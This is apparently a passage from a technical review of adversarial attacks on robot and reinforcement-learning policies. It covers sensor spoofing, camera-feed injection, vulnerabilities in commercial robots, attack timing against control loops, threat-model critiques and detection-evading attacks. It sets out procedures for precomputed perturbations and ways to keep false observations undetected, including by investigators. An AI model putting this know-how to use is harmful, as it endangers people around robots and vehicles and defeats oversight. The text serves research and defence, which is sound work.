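Attackers' control over lidar has improved a great deal. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes a laser attack on the VLP-16, a widely used model. The attackers could stably place at most 60 points, all on the central 8 to 10 vertical lines of the affected area. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) used electromagnetic interference instead of a laser and reported more than 16,000 controllable false points on the same model, as well as a cluster of points in the shape of a pedestrian. The largest number of points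 formed a simple wall around the sensor, so the attackers had not placed 16,000 points one by one.

Other attacks do not let the attacker choose where false points appear. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) describes one that fires laser pulses much faster than the lidar does, which randomises the whole point cloud and may cause a vehicle to miss pedestrians.

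Some newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or give each pulse a signature, which seems to make precise control of their readings harder without preventing crude disruption. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), which makes a robot misjudge its own position by injecting false points, requires a known scan pattern and may work less well against these lidars. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks*, the same features do not protect well enough against jamming.

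*Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on vehicle lidar, grades spoofing by the number of false points, by control over their distance, pattern and shape, and by whether the attack works on a moving vehicle. Those abilities help an attacker create a convincing false object, but a typical white-box perturbation needs a separately chosen change to every input. Most of the evidence also comes from cars. *SoK* (2022) reviewed attacks on the sensors of robotic vehicles, and almost all the lidar spoofing it found targeted autonomous vehicles outdoors.

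Cameras are no easier to control from outside. *GhostImage* (2020) used a projector to make an object detector detect a nonexistent stop sign. A projector cannot place an image directly on a camera's sensor, so the attack relied on lens flare, which is stray light reflected inside the lens. The optics limited the false image's resolution, colours and position. The attack used knowledge of the victim's image classifier to make up for the low resolution, so keeping the model secret may matter more when the attacker's control is coarse.

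The weighted sum that explains the fast gradient sign method gives a rough estimate of how much coarse control weakens an attack. Suppose all the weights are equally large, with random signs, and the attacker can only raise or lower inputs in blocks of 16. Most of the effects within each block cancel out, leaving about 3 units on average instead of 16, so the attack keeps about a fifth of its effect. If the attacker can add light but not remove it, about half of the blocks become useless, and a tenth of the effect remains. On the Atari tensor, that would still be about 16 times the typical effect of random noise with the same budget. Neighbouring inputs in a real network often have similar gradients, which would preserve more of the effect, while errors in aiming and brightness would reduce it.

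Gyroscopes and satellite receivers are different because they report so few numbers. A gyroscope typically measures three turning rates, and loud sound can disturb its vibrating parts. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) cites earlier work on drones as a reason to think a humanoid robot's sensors are vulnerable too. A transmitter that imitates navigation satellites can make a receiver calculate a false position.

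An attacker might control all three values from a gyroscope, but small changes to three values achieve little. In the weighted sum, the advantage over random changes is √n for n inputs, which is 168 for the Atari tensor and 1.7 for three inputs. The attacker would usually have to make the readings badly wrong. A policy that then steers off course may be responding correctly to the readings it received, so its failure would not show that it is brittle.

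### Cables and vehicle networks

An attacker who tampers with images after they leave the sensor doesn't have to deal with lenses and laser timing. *Signing Right Away* (2025), a paper on proving that photographs are genuine, describes a weakness in MIPI CSI-2, a standard link between image sensors and processors. Hardware inserted into this link can replace the camera's video with a fabricated feed, which the device will accept as its own. The attacker needs physical access to each machine, and a video prepared in advance will not match what the robot does next. To perturb the live video, the hardware would also have to read each frame, alter it and pass it on.

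Researchers had assumed that image processor chips were not vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, and some had suggested using them as a defence. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) presented the first attack aimed at these chips. Attacking them is harder because their designs are proprietary and an attacker can't calculate a gradient through them directly, but they still don't reliably filter out perturbations.

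Some vehicles carry camera images over an internal computer network. *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (Peri and Wool, 2024) considers an attacker who has already taken over another device on that network and wants to stop the vehicle, perhaps to steal its cargo. Peri and Wool tested a Kia Niro fitted with a research camera and experimental driver-assistance software. The camera sent uncompressed images without any proof of their origin.

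Peri and Wool could replace a whole frame, a horizontal stripe covering less than a tenth of it, or a small patch containing a traffic sign. A standard object detector recognised the stop signs and red lights they inserted. They ran the attack from the computer attached to the camera, so the experiment did not test the break-in that would have to come first. It also used the detector to stand in for the car's response, so it did not show a car stopping.

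This access gives the attacker precise control over the image. Each frame has 1,936 × 1,216 one-byte pixels, so the attacker can choose about 2.35 million values, over a hundred times as many as the TurtleBot's policy receives. Each pixel records only one colour, and the receiving software estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels, so the attacker cannot set all three independently. An attacker who accounted for this could probably still deliver a fine perturbation. Peri and Wool did not try this, and they assumed that the attacker could not capture, alter and resend the current frame in time.

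They also developed a defence that makes such access much less useful. It changes the width of each camera frame by a few random pixels, so an image inserted at the wrong width is distorted. The best attack against this defence had a 0.2% chance of inserting a recognisable stop sign for 0.2 seconds, whereas stopping the vehicle takes about 2.5 seconds. The defence would probably disrupt a fine perturbation even more, because the perturbation's values have to line up with particular pixels. It assumes that the attacker cannot intercept the commands sent to the camera.

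### Access to commercial robots

A robot's software usually consists of many programs that exchange messages. A camera program publishes images on a named channel, and every program subscribed to it receives them. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* that the Robot Operating System, a widely used framework for building such software, has exploitable weaknesses.

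Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues examined Unitree's G1 humanoid robot. Its programs exchanged unencrypted messages, so anyone on the robot's local network could read its camera video, lidar points, sound and joint measurements, and thus obtain the current observation, without breaking into its computer. Changing the observation is harder, because a false image would have to replace the real one or reach the policy first.

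The researchers also described a flaw that Makris and Finisterre had published on 20 September 2025. It gave anyone within Bluetooth range root access, or full administrator rights. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reported that the flaw affected two four-legged models and two humanoids, and that an infected robot could infect others nearby. The published demonstration only rebooted the robot. An intruder with root access could alter images or sensor readings, but the researchers did not report doing so.

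Unitree's account of the repairs conflicts with an outside check. According to AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a disclosure by a group of security researchers, Unitree said in July that a fix might take years. On 29 September, the company announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. On 7 October, AHA! confirmed that recent updates did not address the flaw.

In 2026, Olivier Laflamme gained root access to a Unitree G1 humanoid robot by two new routes, one over its wired network and the other starting from Bluetooth (Paganini, *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, 2026). The Bluetooth route could reach the computer that controls the robot's movement, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). Laflamme wrote that an intruder could replace the robot's onboard models or tamper with its perception, but he presented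 these as possibilities. That summer, Unitree closed a gap in its cloud service that had let any account holder obtain the key to someone else's robot. When Laflamme published his findings on 27 August, The Hacker News could not identify a firmware release that fixed the flaw behind either route.

These cases do not show how often commercial robots have such flaws. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers focus on Unitree mainly because its robots are affordable and easy to get. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, found large differences in security between manufacturers and described Boston Dynamics' Spot as a widely accepted benchmark. But Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues considered the G1's security the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot, which does not suggest that its competitors are generally safer.

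Sending a robot's observations to a server creates another weak point. LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source robotics software, supports this setup. NVD's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records that the link between robot and server had no authentication or encryption and that the software handled incoming data unsafely. An attacker who could reach the server over a network could run programs on it. OSV's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026) lists all versions up to 0.5.1 as affected, and VPN Central's *Hugging Face LeRobot flaw enables unauthenticated remote code execution* reported that the developers planned a fix for version 0.6.0. An intruder on such a server would find the policy's weights, the incoming observations and the outgoing actions.

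### Rewriting a Tesla's camera input

Tencent Keen Security Lab changed the input of a neural network in a commercial car. The researchers had root access to the Autopilot computer of a Tesla Model S running software from early 2018. Autopilot's networks recognised lanes, vehicles and rain, and separate software decided how to drive. The networks were not reinforcement learning policies, but they received images in much the same way as a policy would.

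The camera images had 1,280 × 960 pixels, with 16 bits per value. The software removed a few lines at the edges, compressed the range of brightness and placed the result in the network's input. The researchers replaced the image at that last step and read the network's output. They found a barely visible perturbation that raised the network's rain score from 0.0113 to 0.8204. When they fed the altered image to the car, the wipers started. In tests on lane recognition, strong noise around the left lane line made the line disappear from the network's output, while weaker noise had almost no effect.

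Root access gave the researchers control over the network's input but not usable weights, because Tesla had compiled parts of the network into a private format. Without gradients, they treated the whole network as a black box and searched for perturbations by trial and error. Each trial took at least a second, far too long to compute a new perturbation for every frame. An intruder with more time might have reconstructed the network.

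The researchers also could not reproduce the perturbation in the physical world, where, they wrote, "there is no way we can alter every pixel". They used pictures on a screen and stickers on the road instead.

Tesla fixed the flaw that gave the researchers root access in its 2018.24 release, before the report came out. It also said, in a reply that Tencent Keen Security Lab published with its summary, that it had never seen a customer affected by any of this research. Similar access to a current car would require a new flaw. The researchers had also used their access to steer the car with a gamepad, so altering its camera images looks like an indirect way to cause harm.

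### Marking the inputs an attacker can reach

A white-box experiment can take these limits into account by dividing the policy's inputs into those that a given attacker can change and those that the attacker cannot. In the notation used for the attack, the policy then receives

xₜ + m · δₜ,

where m has an entry for each input, equal to 1 if the attacker can reach it and 0 if not. The attacker calculates the perturbation as before, but multiplying by m cancels every change to an input that is out of reach.

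*Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* took a step in this direction. Its agent commands one side in a simulated battle and receives several kinds of input. The researchers left one of them alone, the action mask, which rules out invalid actions. They judged that no realistic attacker would alter it. The same reasoning can go further, as the last column suggests:

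| Input | What it contains | Did the study alter it? | Who might alter it in a real system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map image, 256 × 256 values | Terrain and the positions of both sides' units | Yes | Someone who corrupts reports from sensors could move or hide units, but the terrain would probably come from a stored map |
| List of 287 values | Unit types, health, positions and game scores | Yes | Corrupted reports could change the details of units, but the software calculates the scores itself |
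| Action mask | Which actions the rules allow | No | Only someone inside the agent's own software |
| Control group | Which group of units receives the next order | Not named among the altered inputs | Only someone inside the agent's own software |

The study also shows that the damage depends on which inputs an attacker can reach. The researchers attacked the map and the list separately, over 100 simulated battles each. For budgets below 0.5, changing the map alone did about as much damage as changing both, and small changes to the list alone did little. The weighted sum would predict a similar result, since the list supplies only 0.4% of the values. One agent seemed to depend more on the list, but it was poorly trained and the researchers drew no conclusion from it.

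An attacker who can reach an input cannot necessarily set it to any value. The attack on the map could change the brightness of each pixel separately. But if the software draws the map from reports of where units are, someone who corrupts a report can add, remove or move a unit, but cannot make the whole map slightly noisy. A realistic test would let the attacker change the reports and then run the software that draws the map. Similarly, a test of an attacker on the vehicle's network should let them choose only whole-number grey levels in the raw camera frame, then pass that frame through the actual preprocessing.

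Which inputs count as reachable also depends on the attacker. Huang, Ye and colleagues assumed an attacker who could place a printed patch on the floor, so they marked the TurtleBot's camera image as reachable and its 36 lidar distances as unreachable. An attacker with root access to the robot could reach every input.

Inputs that the attacker cannot reach may offer less protection than they appear to. Peri and Wool point out that driver-assistance software often reacts to a confident detection by a single sensor, because ignoring a real obstacle is dangerous. A false stop sign in one camera could therefore trigger a reaction even if every other sensor works correctly. Huang, Ye and colleagues planted a hidden response to the patch while training the TurtleBot's policy, which combined camera and lidar inputs. With three earlier methods of planting it, the patch triggered the intended behaviour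 in 21% to 57% of trials on the real robot. Their own method, designed to cope with lidar readings outside the attacker's control, raised that to 83.5%.

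## Whether the attack can keep up with the control loop

An attacker who can rewrite the observation also has to do it before the policy acts. Many simulators pause until they receive the next action, so researchers can take several seconds to compute each perturbation without penalty, whereas a real robot keeps moving during that time.

At 60 frames a second, an Atari game leaves 1/60 of a second, or 16.7 ms, between frames. In that time the attacker must read the observation, compute a perturbation and write it back, and the agent must still respond. Tekgul and colleagues express the attacker's share as

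T_max = 1/(frame rate) − (agent's response time).

The response time covers running the network and carrying out the action. In Pong, T_max was 16.3 ms for an agent trained with DQN and 15.7 ms for agents trained with PPO or A2C, another common algorithm. The agents therefore needed only about 0.4 to 1 ms to respond.

### Which attacks are too slow

Tekgul and colleagues gave three reasons for calling earlier attacks impractical: some solve a slow optimisation problem for each perturbation, some try many altered observations on the agent and reset the environment between attempts, and some alter frames that the agent has already stored. Resetting should matter less to an attacker who has the weights, because they can test altered observations on a copy of the policy while the real agent keeps running. Stored frames are a more serious obstacle, because an attacker who intercepts images on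 their way to the agent can change only the newest one.

Their abstract also contrasts an online cost of about 0.027 ms for the new attacks with about 1.8 ms for earlier ones. The 1.8 ms matches the average cost of FGSM against the three Pong agents, (1.3 + 2.1 + 2.1)/3. That is only about a ninth of the time available, so FGSM was already fast enough. These are the costs they measured in Pong:

| Attack | Computation beforehand | Computation during play | Within T_max? |
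|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | None | 1.3–2.1 ms per perturbation | Yes, but it must rewrite stored frames |
| OSFW | None | 5.3–7.2 s per episode | No |
| OSFW(U) | 5.3–7.2 s | 0.027 ms | Yes |
| UAP-S | 11–42 s | 0.027 ms | Yes |
| UAP-O | 56–138 s | 0.027 ms | Yes |

OSFW, from Xiao and colleagues, is the only attack in the table that misses the limit. It averages the gradients over the first frames of an episode, computes one perturbation from the average and adds it to every later frame. Its computation takes hundreds of times longer than T_max. On two simulated walking robots, it took about 20 ms, against a limit of 7.9 ms.

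Xiao and colleagues nevertheless list this attack as real-time. The disagreement is partly about which step has to meet the deadline. An attacker could compute the perturbation in the background while the game continues, and adding it once it is finished is quick. Tekgul and colleagues calculate that the attack would then start 102 decisions late on average. Their agents choose an action every fourth frame, so that is about seven seconds of play. The delay could weaken the attack but would not necessarily prevent it.

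Xiao and colleagues class two other methods as too slow: the optimiser of Carlini and Wagner, which searches for a very small perturbation in many steps, and the estimation of a fresh gradient from queries for every frame. One full estimate on the Atari tensor needs 56,448 queries, which would take more than 20 seconds at 0.4 ms each.

### Perturbations computed in advance

A universal perturbation moves the slow work to before the attack. Tekgul and colleagues copy the victim's network and record one episode. They keep only the observations where the network's estimated values differ most between actions, since a wrong choice is likely to cost more there. Starting from a perturbation r of zero, the procedure goes through these observations one by one:

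1. If adding r already changes the agent's action, move on.
2. If not, find the smallest extra change Δr that does.
3. Add Δr to r, and cut back any entry that exceeds ε.
4. Repeat until r changes the action in 95% of the observations, or until a limit on the number of passes.

Step 2 uses a method called DeepFool, which treats the network as linear near the current input. Let g be the gap in estimated value between the agent's chosen action and a rival action, and let w be the difference between the gradients of those two values. The extra change is then

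Δr = |g| · w / ‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared entries of w. In a linear network this closes the gap exactly, because w·Δr = |g|, and no shorter change would. A real network bends, so DeepFool repeats the step until the action changes.

UAP-S computes a separate pattern for each of the four stacked frames, while UAP-O uses the same pattern for all four. UAP-O is easier to deliver. If the agent's stack advances one frame at a time, each frame passes through all four positions, so UAP-S would need to change the pattern on a frame the agent has already stored. OSFW(U) is a simpler alternative that applies Xiao and colleagues' averaging to the recorded episode instead of the live one.

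Tekgul and colleagues tested the attacks on agents trained with DQN, PPO and A2C to play Breakout, Freeway and Pong, using ten episodes for each result. FGSM did the most damage. UAP-S came second almost every time, and it at least halved the return in every case once ε reached 0.004. At ε = 0.01, every attack destroyed the agents' performance except against the PPO agent in Freeway, while random noise caused no significant drop. The DQN agent normally won at Pong by 21 points, but it lost by 21 under UAP-S and by an average of 19.8 under UAP-O.

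A budget of 0.01 is about two and a half grey levels, so rounding to 8 bits could leave much of the perturbation intact. However, the researchers added it to frames that the software had already shrunk and converted to grey. The attacks solve the timing problem but not the problem of getting access to those frames.

The simulated robots were a two-legged walker and a humanoid, and each result comes from 50 episodes. Here UAP-S and UAP-O are identical because the policy receives only one observation at a time. The universal perturbation did more damage than FGSM to the walker at budgets of 0.12 and above, while FGSM was the strongest attack on the humanoid. The attacks needed a budget of about 0.2 to work well. One likely reason is that they used the network that estimates how good a situation is, not the policy network. An observation that looks worse does not always lead to a worse action.

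One perturbation can work throughout an Atari game partly because the frames resemble each other. To see how much this matters, Tekgul and colleagues computed an OSFW(U) perturbation for a classifier of varied photographs, which it fooled at most 30% of the time. They cite a 78% success rate for the method behind UAP-S. A robot that moves between rooms or drives in changing weather would probably be harder to attack with a single pattern than a Pong agent, but success would also depend heavily on the method.

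### One mask for each action

A single universal perturbation makes the agent act wrongly without controlling which wrong action it takes. Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019), in *CopyCAT*, computed a separate perturbation, or mask, for each action the agent can take. The mask δₐ for action a is the one that maximises the average of

log π(a | xₜ + δₐ, earlier frames)

over 10,000 recorded observations, with every entry within ε and a further setting that keeps the mask's total size down. The mask changes only the newest frame, so the attacker never has to touch the agent's memory.

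At each step of the attack, the attacker runs a second policy of their choice once on the current observation to pick an action, then adds the mask for that action. This requires no gradient, but the attacker has to read the observation unless the plan is as simple as always making the agent do nothing.

Hussenot and colleagues attacked DQN agents, using a stronger agent trained with the Rainbow algorithm as the second policy. They chose three games in which Rainbow scores higher than DQN, so full control would raise the victim's score to Rainbow's level. This is a stricter test than lowering the score. With budgets of roughly 0.04 and above, the masks redirected more than 99% of the actions and the scores matched Rainbow's. In one setting, the masks redirected 85% of the actions, but this partial control was not enough to match Rainbow's score.

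For comparison, they computed a new FGSM perturbation for the newest frame at every step. In Space Invaders it redirected at most about 75% of the actions, and it never reproduced Rainbow's score. Schott and colleagues describe universal perturbations as less effective than ones made for each observation, and the Atari results for UAP-S agree. The masks probably did better than FGSM here because the attacker optimized each mask in advance over many gradient steps, while FGSM takes a single step.

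*CopyCAT* is inconsistent about whether FGSM is fast enough. It says in its review of earlier work that computing a gradient at every step is infeasible in real time, but it treats FGSM as usable in real time in its experiments. The later timings in Pong support the view that FGSM is usable in real time, at least for networks of that size.

### Attacking fewer steps and fewer pixels

Lin and colleagues perturbed only a quarter of the steps, which makes an attack harder to detect but does not give the attacker more time to compute each perturbation. The attacker has to run the policy on every observation to recognise the critical moments, and can start computing a perturbation only once such a moment arrives. The deadline is therefore the same as when attacking every step. Lin and colleagues used the Carlini–Wagner optimiser, so their attack would probably miss that deadline.

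They also tried to lure agents into a chosen situation. A model predicted future frames, a planner searched for actions that led to that situation, and the attacker computed a perturbation to make the agent take the first of those actions. The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where randomly appearing enemies made the future harder to predict. Because the attacker plans again at every step, it needs even more computation than the timed attack.

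Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, limited the number of pixels as well as the number of frames. They tested agents trained by four algorithms on six Atari games. The attacker could submit observations and see the resulting action probabilities, but could not see the policy's weights. It attacked only when the policy put most of the probability on a few actions. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates its best candidates, then searched for pixels that would change the agent's action.

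In Breakout, changing one pixel of the 84 × 84 frame, about 0.01% of it, cut the reward of all four agents by more than half. In most games, four pixels or fewer were enough to defeat the policies almost completely. The most extreme result was for the DQN agent in Breakout:

- share of frames attacked: 6 of 535, or about 1%
- pixels changed in each attacked frame: 1
- average reward: 224 without the attack and 13.7 with it, a loss of 94%

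Breakout is easy to attack this way. A player has five lives and loses one for each missed ball, so six well-timed errors can end the game. An attacker would need to cause more errors if the agent could recover from them. The attack changed few pixels, but it could set each one to any brightness from black to white. Qu and colleagues compare a single-pixel attack to a sticker on a stop sign, but their algorithm chose a new pixel for each attacked frame, which isn't possible with a sticker.

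The search could take up to 400 queries per attacked frame. The DQN agent needed 0.4 ms per query in Pong, so the longest search would take 160 ms, or almost ten frames. The search often finished much sooner when it started from the perturbation that had worked on the previous attacked frame. Sometimes the old perturbation worked without any search, so a perturbation that arrives a frame late can still work.

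Precomputed masks would suit selective attacks better. Recognising a critical moment takes one run of the policy, and adding a stored mask takes 0.027 ms, so on the computer used for the Pong timings an attacker could do both in about 1 ms.

### Larger and slower agents

The Pong timings come from a small network on a workstation with a powerful graphics processor. The table below extends the calculation to a legged robot and to a VLA with billions of parameters. The Pong and simulated walker rows use measurements by Tekgul and colleagues, and the other three rows use assumed timings for illustration. The last column is the number of whole gradient computations that fit in the time left.

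| Agent | Time between observations | Agent's response | Time left | One gradient | Gradients that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, DQN | 16.7 ms | 0.4 ms | 16.3 ms | 1.3 ms | 12 |
| Simulated two-legged walker | 8 ms | 0.1 ms | 7.9 ms | 0.31 ms | 25 |
| Legged robot, 50 decisions a second | 20 ms | 1 ms | 19 ms | 3.1 ms | 6 |
| VLA that starts again as soon as it finishes | 100 ms | 100 ms | 0 ms | 300 ms | 0 |
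| VLA that plans half a second of movement at a time | 500 ms | 100 ms | 400 ms | 300 ms | 1 |

The legged robot's row assumes a network like the simulated walker's on a computer ten times slower, which gives 0.31 × 10 = 3.1 ms per gradient. For the VLA, the table assumes that computing a gradient takes three times as long as the agent's response. The ratio was between two and four in Pong, but it could differ for a VLA, whose response may involve producing several outputs in sequence. An attacker with a faster computer could also shorten the gradient time.

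A small policy on a legged robot therefore gets little protection from its speed. A large model is better protected because its own computation uses much of the available time. Zhang and colleagues' attack on OpenVLA needed four gradient steps per image to do most of its damage. At 300 ms each, those steps would take 1.2 seconds, although the real figure should be lower because their gradients went through only part of the model. Patches and universal perturbations avoid this delay because the attacker computes them beforehand.

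Moving the data also takes time, which the table does not include. Each camera frame in Peri and Wool's vehicle experiment held about 2.35 million bytes, or 18.8 million bits. On a link that carries a billion bits a second, one frame takes 18.8 ms to arrive. An attacker who needs the whole frame to compute a gradient can't start until then. With a universal perturbation, the attacker could alter each value as it passes and add almost no delay.

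Some agents have no tight control loop. Qu and colleagues give the example of policies that recommend treatment for patients with sepsis, where time may pass between reading the data and acting on it. Even a slow optimiser could finish computing an attack in that time.

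## Whether an attacker with this access would choose this attack

An intruder who has a policy's weights and can rewrite its observations before each decision could carry out the attack from the simulator experiments. But someone with that much control over a machine can usually do harm in simpler ways. This is probably the most serious objection to treating the experiments as predictions of what attackers will do.

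### Sabotage without perturbations

On many robots, the same computer runs the policy and sends its actions to the motors. An intruder with administrator rights on that computer can alter the observation tensor, but can usually also overwrite the actions, replace the policy or shut the robot down, none of which requires a gradient.

Overwriting the actions also gives the intruder more control. If the true observation is x, a perturbation within the budget can produce only the actions in the set

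R(x) = { π(x + δ), with every entry of δ between −ε and ε }.

An intruder who can overwrite the agent's actions can send any series of actions that perturbed observations could cause, as well as any other. Overwriting actions can therefore always do at least as much damage as perturbing observations.

Suppose a policy sets a car's steering angle as a weighted sum of its inputs. Changing each input by at most ε can change the angle by at most ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). If the absolute weights add up to 50 degrees and ε is 0.1, the attacker can turn the wheels up to 5 degrees from the angle the policy would have chosen. An attacker who can overwrite the steering command can turn them as far as they go.

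Perturbing observations sometimes gives an attacker almost as much control as choosing the agent's actions directly. Hussenot and colleagues computed masks that redirected more than 99% of an Atari agent's actions, so R(x) must have contained nearly every action the attacker wanted. Even then, the perturbations could do no more damage than direct control.

Tekgul and colleagues accept this argument. They let their attacker read the agent's memory but not change it, because an attacker who could rewrite the memory would not need to compute perturbations. But their experiments altered frames that the software had already processed. An attacker who could do that on a real agent would probably have the write access that their threat model rules out.

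### A test for threat models

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked when a threat model is worth studying for the sake of security. They had reviewed more than fifty papers on defending models, mostly image classifiers, against small perturbations. One of the authors was Goodfellow, who had helped to introduce the fast gradient sign method. Their argument amounts to three requirements:

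- There is at least one real product, service or system that somebody has reason to attack in this way.
- The researchers spell out the attacker's goal, knowledge and options, including whether the attacker can choose the original input or has to alter a given one.
- The attacker has no easier route to the same goal. If there is a route that doesn't depend on the model making a mistake, the threat model may miss what matters for the system's security.

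They then looked for real situations to match different limits on the attacker:

| Limit on the attacker's input | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody may be able to tell it from the original | No compelling example found |
| It must keep the original content | Someone illegally streams a boxing match and alters the video to get past a copyright filter |
| It must not look suspicious | Someone banned from a building disguises their face to get past cameras and guards |
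| It must deliver a payload | Spam has to carry its advertisement, and malware has to work |
| None | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

In many of these situations, a subtle change would help the attacker by making the attack easier to deny or letting it continue longer. But the attacker could fall back on an obvious change if the subtle one failed. Gilmer and colleagues also knew of no applied work that had used the small-perturbation rules to secure a real system.

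Papers often justify those rules with the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it over. Knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Designers of self-driving cars have to prepare for missing signs anyway, since the wind also blows them down.

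They also showed that a defence against small changes can fail against crude ones. They attacked a handwritten-digit classifier that had a well-tested defence against small perturbations, altering only the background of each image but not limiting the size of the change. The digits remained readable, but the attack succeeded every time. A simpler attack, which needed no access to the model's weights, drew a line across the image at a random angle and caused an error after a median of six attempts.

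Observation attacks on robots have trouble meeting the first and third requirements. Experiments usually specify the budget and the attacker's knowledge precisely, but they rarely identify a real attacker who would need a small perturbation. The attacker may also be able to take over the robot's motors, an easier route that doesn't exist with an image classifier.

Gilmer and colleagues did not want researchers to stop studying small perturbations. In much of the early work, researchers had no security motive and wanted to understand why networks make such surprising mistakes. Those mistakes are worth fixing even if no attacker would exploit them. A small budget also makes testing easier, because when a change is too small to alter the correct answer, researchers can reuse the original label without asking a person to check the new image.

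Goodfellow's co-authors argued that a model that makes mistakes on a larger share of possible inputs should be easier to attack. Goodfellow disagreed, saying that an attacker cares more about whether mistakes are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. The fast gradient sign method reliably finds such mistakes, even though they make up a tiny share of all possible inputs.

### Access to the sensors but not the motors

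Some attackers can change a policy's observations but can't directly control its actions. The intruder in Peri and Wool's vehicle experiment controls a device on the camera's network, which need not be connected to the brakes or steering. The argument that an attacker would take direct control instead doesn't apply to such an intruder.

Signing commands can make the sensors a more attractive target if the sensor data are unsigned. A digital signature lets a motor controller confirm that a command came from the policy's computer and reject one forged elsewhere on the network, but a command that the policy computes from a false image still carries a valid signature. Limits on speed or steering do not give an attacker the same reason to work through the policy, because they block an excessive command whether the attacker forged it or tricked the policy into giving it.

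An attacker who controls the camera feed has simpler options than a small perturbation. They can black out the feed, repeat an old frame or insert a picture of a stop sign, as Peri and Wool did. These attacks need neither the policy's weights nor a new calculation for each frame. Tekgul and colleagues exclude swapped frames and random noise from their threat model because they consider both too easy to detect. If the attacker can use these simpler attacks, the case for small perturbations depends on how well they avoid detection.

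Control engineers have studied falsified sensor readings for years under the name of false data injection. A well-known example is the 2009 paper *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, by Liu, Ning and Reiter. A grid's operator estimates the state of the network from many meters and uses the overlap between them to catch faulty readings. In a simplified linear model, the readings are

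z = Hx + e,

where x is the true state, H describes how each reading depends on it and e is measurement noise. The software computes an estimate x̂ and raises an alarm if the readings differ too much from Hx̂, which are the readings it would expect. An attacker who wants to shift the estimate by c adds Hc to the readings. The estimate becomes x̂ + c, and the difference that the alarm monitors is

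(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

This is the same as before the attack, so the alarm stays silent however large c is.

For example, a robot in a 10-metre corridor might measure its distance to the walls behind and in front of it. The two distances should add up to 10 metres (ignoring the robot's own length). An attacker who adds 2 metres to one reading and subtracts 2 from the other makes the robot misjudge its position by 2 metres, but the total is still 10. If the attacker controlled only one sensor, the total would be wrong and the robot could notice.

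False data injection shows that an attacker can do harm through sensors alone, but it differs from a white-box attack on a policy. The attacker needs to know how the sensor readings depend on the state of the grid, but doesn't need the weights of a neural network. The false readings have to agree with each other, but they can be far from the true ones. The operator or controller may respond sensibly to the false readings, so the resulting harm does not show that either is brittle.

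### Stuxnet and hidden causes

Stuxnet is the best-known real case of an attacker falsifying sensor readings. The malware, discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. It recorded readings from normal operation and replayed them during the sabotage, so the plant appeared to be working properly. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) cites Stuxnet as evidence that effective attackers prioritize avoiding detection.

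Stuxnet, however, caused the damage by taking over the industrial controllers that ran the equipment, and used false readings only to hide what was happening. In a white-box observation attack, the false readings cause the harm. Stuxnet therefore fits the objection quite well, because its attackers could change both the readings and the commands, and they used commands to do the damage. The false readings were a recording that only had to look normal, so they required no gradient and did not have to stay close to the true readings.

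Perturbing a robot's observations could hide the cause of an accident, whereas overwriting its actions could be detected. Suppose the robot stores every observation its policy receives and every action it takes, and an investigator later reruns the policy on the stored observations. The rerun would expose an intruder who had overwritten the actions, because the policy would produce different ones. If the intruder had perturbed the observations instead, the rerun would produce the same actions, and the accident would look like the policy's own mistake.

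This works only if the robot stores the altered observations. A second recording made closer to the sensor, before the attacker's changes, would reveal the difference. The altered images would also have to look ordinary to an investigator, which is a good reason for a small perturbation budget, but only for an attacker who expects an investigation and cares about its outcome.

### What a small budget hides

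During normal operation, nobody looks at the observation tensor. An Atari agent's 84×84 grey frames exist only in memory, and many robots' inputs are lists of numbers that would mean little to a person. Keeping the perturbation small therefore helps the attacker only if it gets the altered observations past software that checks them.

The size of a perturbation is a poor guide to how noticeable it is. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting an image by one pixel. A person would hardly notice, but the change is large by the usual measures because it alters so many pixels. Software can also detect changes that are small by those measures.

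Franzmeyer and colleagues tested attacks in CartPole, a simulated task in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. One attack, limited to small changes to the agent's observations, reduced the average reward only from 500 to 485, but a detector still flagged it in 87% of episodes. The detector had learned how observations normally follow one another, and even small changes can break that pattern because the altered observations don't match how the cart and pole would move.

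### False observations that stay consistent

Franzmeyer and colleagues designed attacks that preserve the pattern. They assume that the victim compares what it sees during deployment with what it saw in training. The attacker tries to make the return as low as possible while satisfying

KL(ρ ‖ ρ′) ≤ d.

Here ρ is the probability of each sequence of observations and actions without an attack, and ρ′ is its probability under attack. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how easily someone could tell the two distributions apart. It is the average of log(ρ/ρ′) over sequences without an attack. If it is zero, no test on these sequences can do better than guessing. The limit d sets how detectable the attack may be.

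They illustrate this with a one-step task. It starts in state A a third of the time and state B two thirds of the time, and the right action depends on the state. An attacker who always reports the wrong state reduces the victim's average return from 1 to 0. But the victim now sees A two thirds of the time, so after enough episodes it can tell that something is wrong.

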